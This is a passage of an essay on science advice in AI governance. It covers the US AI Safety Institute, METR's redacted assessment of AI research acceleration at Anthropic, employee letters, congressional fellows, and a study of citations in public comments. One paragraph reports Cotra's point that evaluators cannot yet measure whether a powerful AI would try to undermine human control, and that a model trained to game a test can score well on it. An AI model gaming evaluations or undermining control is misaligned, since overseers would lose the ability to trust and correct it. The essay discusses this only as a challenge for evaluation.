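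The American AI Safety Institute's role is close to that of Pielke's science arbiter, and its staff have tried to keep it that way. Reich (2025), in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, describes ten months at the institute, whose job was to inform the people who might write laws. Reich, a political philosopher, worried that the public would see it as certifying models as safe. The staff kept insisting that "we are not a safety certification agency", because they ran a narrow range of tests and did not assess a model's ordinary uses.

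AI companies had less reason to insist on the difference. As Reich points out, government tests let them say that they were not judging their own products, which might also help them in court after a disaster. If the institute finds that a chatbot is little use to a would-be terrorist, and the company then advertises that the government has tested it, a parent may conclude that the chatbot is safe for a child.

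The American institute also began in a weak position. Companies gave it access to their models voluntarily, and Congress had neither authorised nor funded it. The Commerce Department paid for it with what Reich calls "couch change", and Stanford University paid Reich's salary. No company had withdrawn by early 2025, but an arbiter that needs companies' permission to see the evidence risks losing access if it quarrels with them often.

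Reich thought the focus on national security would help the institute survive a change of president, since both parties worry about weapons and cyberattacks. That was shrewd, but it meant leaving out other harms for reasons that had little to do with science. Reich also hoped to use the institute as a "bully pulpit" to get AI researchers to adopt professional standards like those in medicine. The aim was good, but an arbiter doesn't usually use its position to promote a cause.

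### METR at Anthropic

The nonprofit METR says its purpose is to inform the public about the risks and capabilities of advanced AI. It has worked with most of the leading American AI companies and also helps the British institute and the European Union's AI Office.

METR's most ambitious piece of arbitration is its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of the company's models.

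METR started from an index that combines many tests of a model's ability into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true ratio were 1.3 or 3.

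METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain. On the simplest reading, without AI's help Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace instead of twice.

A good arbiter should provide this, but much of it is lost when other people repeat the answer. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summed up the finding as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. It left out the range and the fact that the finding applies only to well-specified tasks.

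METR has contradicted Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) judged that the company's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, the report relied on a staff survey with too small a sample. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's August report, METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

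*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public in August with what it told METR. Publicly, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Its private central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both descriptions are true, but "less than two" sounds more reassuring, and only someone who had seen the private version could have pointed this out.

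### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

Anthropic allowed METR to publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers speed up. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions included METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. A government would particularly want that analysis, because bottlenecks could determine whether AI R&D keeps accelerating.

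METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what is missing. Gaps this large can be avoided. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what it noted in the text.

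Outsiders can repeat the public part of the calculation, but they will get a figure between 1.1 and 2.9, depending on their choices. They can't see all of METR's reasons for settling on two. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so its conclusion depended on judgement as well as data.

How much a minister should rely on a conclusion like this depends partly on how often METR would report a large speed-up that doesn't exist. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she thinks there is a 50% chance of a large speed-up, and that METR would report one in 80% of the cases where it exists and in 20% of the cases where it doesn't. METR's report should then raise her estimate to 80%. If she suspects instead that METR's staff share the AI industry's assumptions and would report a speed-up in 60% of the cases where there is none, her estimate should rise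 only to 57%. Other scientists could help her choose between the 20% and 60% figures if they could read the evidence.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, gives some grounds for suspicion of METR. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

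Gyges wrote in September, before the assessment came out. METR's finding of a twofold acceleration is weak evidence against the criticism, because Amodei was already warning about acceleration and the finding supports his case. The two reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are better evidence of independence, since METR criticised Anthropic in both. But the redactions support what Gyges says about authority. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require redactions under the closer arrangement it announced in October.

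Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. It also explains that some information is withheld because it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The first reason is strong. So is the worry about speeding up other developers, because a full account of how AI accelerates research might add to the danger METR was measuring. But readers can't tell whether a given redaction protects the public or the business.

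Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, thinks it is premature to talk of "auditing" AI companies (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control, and a good score on a test may only mean that training taught the model to game it. People can trust an accountant's signature without seeing the books because they know which rules the accountant applied. AI evaluators have no such rules yet, and other scientists can't help develop them if they have to take the evaluators' judgement on trust.

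Somebody who answers to the public could read the full version without publishing it. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should obtain it, by subpoena if necessary. Staff at the British or American institute could also read it and say whether they agree with METR. This would give ministers a second opinion from people with no need to protect Anthropic's trade secrets, and that opinion would be worth more if the institute also ran tests of its own. In discussing METR's access to Anthropic, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face similarly argued that evaluators also need expertise and repeatable tests.

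METR doesn't always stay in the arbiter's role. Its *Updates* include suggestions to American agencies about reporting requirements and safeguards. In September 2026 its president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony on AI agents, including how to anticipate future incidents better. Some of its proposals concern what companies should disclose and what access outside investigators need. An evaluator is well placed to know this, but it also has an interest, since more outside investigation means more work for organisations like METR. That interest is at least easy to see, and METR makes its recommendations openly.

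### Company leaders and staff

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that would let the world "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

The signatories were openly issue advocates, but their request would also have given the government more options. A country can't choose an enforceable international slowdown until someone has worked out how to check that everyone is complying. The chemists who invented substitutes for chlorofluorocarbons also gave governments a new option.

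Many employees of AI companies own shares in them, so a slowdown could cost them money. People are usually right to take a warning more seriously when the speaker stands to lose by it. But an international slowdown would also restrain rival companies, which could help a company that is ahead keep its lead.

The 1,100 signatories' opinions are far from independent, because they read the same internal results and talk to one another at work. Like METR, they can't publish much of what they have seen. The letter is good evidence that many people inside these companies are worried, but it doesn't give an official enough information to judge whether they are right.

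Company leaders have more power over the outcome and attract more suspicion. Amodei's November plan includes the legal wait before a new model can help to build the next. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes regulatory capture as regulated companies using their position to shape rules that benefit them or preserve their power. It also cites the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule can match a group's preferences without capture, since companies and the public sometimes want the same thing.

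To justify the charge, Sacks would need to show that the plan would benefit Anthropic at the public's expense. Anthropic might well gain, because a rich company can afford lawyers, evaluators and delays that would ruin a smaller one. But the wait would apply only to models significantly more capable than earlier ones, and a leading company builds more of those than a small one. Whether the public would lose depends on how dangerous rapid progress is, and Sacks and Amodei disagree about that. An investor in technology companies may also gain if Congress does nothing, so neither side can settle the matter by pointing to the other's interests.

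A more specific worry is that the advocate controls some of the arbiter's evidence. Amodei wants a law partly because AI is speeding up AI research, and Anthropic decided how much of METR's evidence on that speedup the public could read. Nobody has shown that Anthropic removed anything that weakened Amodei's case, but a legislator who suspects it did cannot check. Letting a government institute read the full assessment would do more to answer Sacks than another essay would.

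### Policy fellows in Washington

Company leaders sign their proposals, but the best-known charge of stealth advocacy in AI policy concerned people few voters had heard of. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy, which had a strong interest in catastrophic risks from AI and ties to leading AI companies. Critics said that the fellows were drawing officials' attention away from harms AI was already causing and towards an imagined apocalypse, and that this would suit those companies.

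Horizon described itself as nonpartisan, and Open Philanthropy stressed that the two organisations were separate. That December, Politico reported that companies including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were also helping to pay for AI fellows in Senate offices, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Evidently, people who feared a catastrophe were not the only ones funding such fellows.

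The arrangement is also legal and fairly ordinary. Stanford paid Reich's salary at the American institute under a law that lets outside bodies pay for full-time federal employees. Reich, a former board member of the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew, admits that people from other countries find the arrangement mystifying.

To establish stealth advocacy in Pielke's sense, one would have to know what a fellow told the senator and which options the fellow left out, not just who pays the fellow's salary. A donor doesn't need to give instructions, because it can fund people who already share its concerns, and all of them may give sincere advice. The senator's staff will know that a colleague the office doesn't pay has an outside funder, but readers of the resulting bill probably won't. The obvious remedy is to publish each fellow's funder beside the name of the office.

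Events since 2023 have made the fellows' subject look less eccentric. Cotra notes that after a series of incidents in 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. A senator whose staff understood loss of control three years earlier may have been better prepared. This suggests the fellows' knowledge was useful, but it doesn't answer the complaints about disclosure or about other harms receiving too little attention.

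The argument has also become more public. Evaluators testify to the Senate under their own names, company staff sign public letters, and critics such as Sacks now complain more about self-interest than about hidden influence.

### What commenters cite

Tran and colleagues at the University of Washington looked for similar roles in public comments to US federal agencies. When an agency proposes a rule, it must invite comments and consider them before issuing the final version. Agencies also ask for comments when they are only gathering information.

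Tran and colleagues found 40 of these proposals and requests, from ten agencies, that were strongly related to AI and had led to some official response. These 40 had drawn 13,698 comments. The researchers removed mass mailings and comments shorter than two pages, which left 2,664, then used AI models to find every source the remaining comments cited. A little over half of the 26,540 sources were websites, and the rest were research articles, government documents and legal sources.

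The table compares the number of citations commenters make with the number a business would make in a comment of the same length. A figure of 2 means twice as many.

| Commenter | All citations | Research articles | Role, according to Tran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Business** | 1.0 | 1.0 | Issue advocate |
| **Trade association or coalition** | 1.7 | 1.1 | Issue advocate |
| **Civil society group** | 2.3 | 3.4 | Honest broker |
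| **University** | 2.4 | 8.2 | Close to science arbiter |
| **Government body** | 2.2 | 5.6 | Close to science arbiter |
| **Individual** | 0.6 | 0.6 | None given |

Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as companies did. Tran and colleagues suspect that companies write informally and leave the legal arguments to their associations.

They had also expected businesses to cite their own work more than others did, as food companies do in public health consultations, but found no reliable difference between types of commenter. More than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the study cited themselves at least once, but 38 of them made 55% of all the self-citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations.

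Preprints, which are papers not yet peer reviewed, made up 42% of the citations to research. Once the researchers allowed for differences between individual organisations, no type of commenter relied on preprints more than another. Preprints made up 64% of businesses' citations to their own research, compared with 38.5% for universities, but that comparison rests on only 117 business citations. Tran and colleagues found that 40% of the research universities cited was their own, compared with 16% for businesses, which does not support their conclusion that businesses refer to their own research most often.

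In these comments, businesses supplied less technical evidence than universities or campaigners did. This counts against a common fear about AI policy, that companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence nobody else can match. But companies may not need to do so in comments, since they can also lobby, testify to Congress and talk to the press. The business category also covers any firm that commented, so it doesn't isolate the companies that build the most advanced models.

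### Citations and policy options

Tran and colleagues call civil society groups honest brokers because they cited every kind of source more often than businesses did, without concentrating on any one kind. The researchers reason that evidence from many sources leaves more options open. Businesses cited few sources, mostly websites, and the researchers take this as a sign that businesses were relying on their status and experience to narrow the options.

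But Pielke distinguishes the two roles by how an adviser affects the range of policy options, and Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not record which options a comment endorses. They also didn't examine how commenters used each citation. They say their measures indicate a comment's capacity to broaden or narrow the evidence, not its author's role, but a few lines later they call the business figures "clear evidence" of issue advocacy.

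In a hypothetical example, a campaign group and a software company both comment on the proposed 60-day wait. The campaign group cites forty sources, including research papers, laws and newspaper articles, all to argue that the government should halt AI development. The company cites two websites and sets out four ways of designing the wait, with the drawbacks of each, but recommends none of them. By Pielke's definitions, the company is the honest broker and the campaign group is the issue advocate, although counting citations would suggest the opposite.

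Citations also don't capture evidence that appears nowhere else. A company that reports how long its own safety tests take gives an agency useful information without citing anyone. In a survey that Tran and colleagues mention, 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations, and those data may well be the commenter's own.

The study is still a useful record of who brings what evidence to American regulators, and its most interesting result may be how much organisations of the same type differ. To learn which of them act as honest brokers, researchers could have two people read each of a few hundred comments from the study, without knowing who wrote them. The readers would list every policy the comment discusses, and mark any that it recommends or that the agency had not already proposed. A group that cites forty papers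 in support of one policy would then count as an advocate, whether it was a company or a charity.
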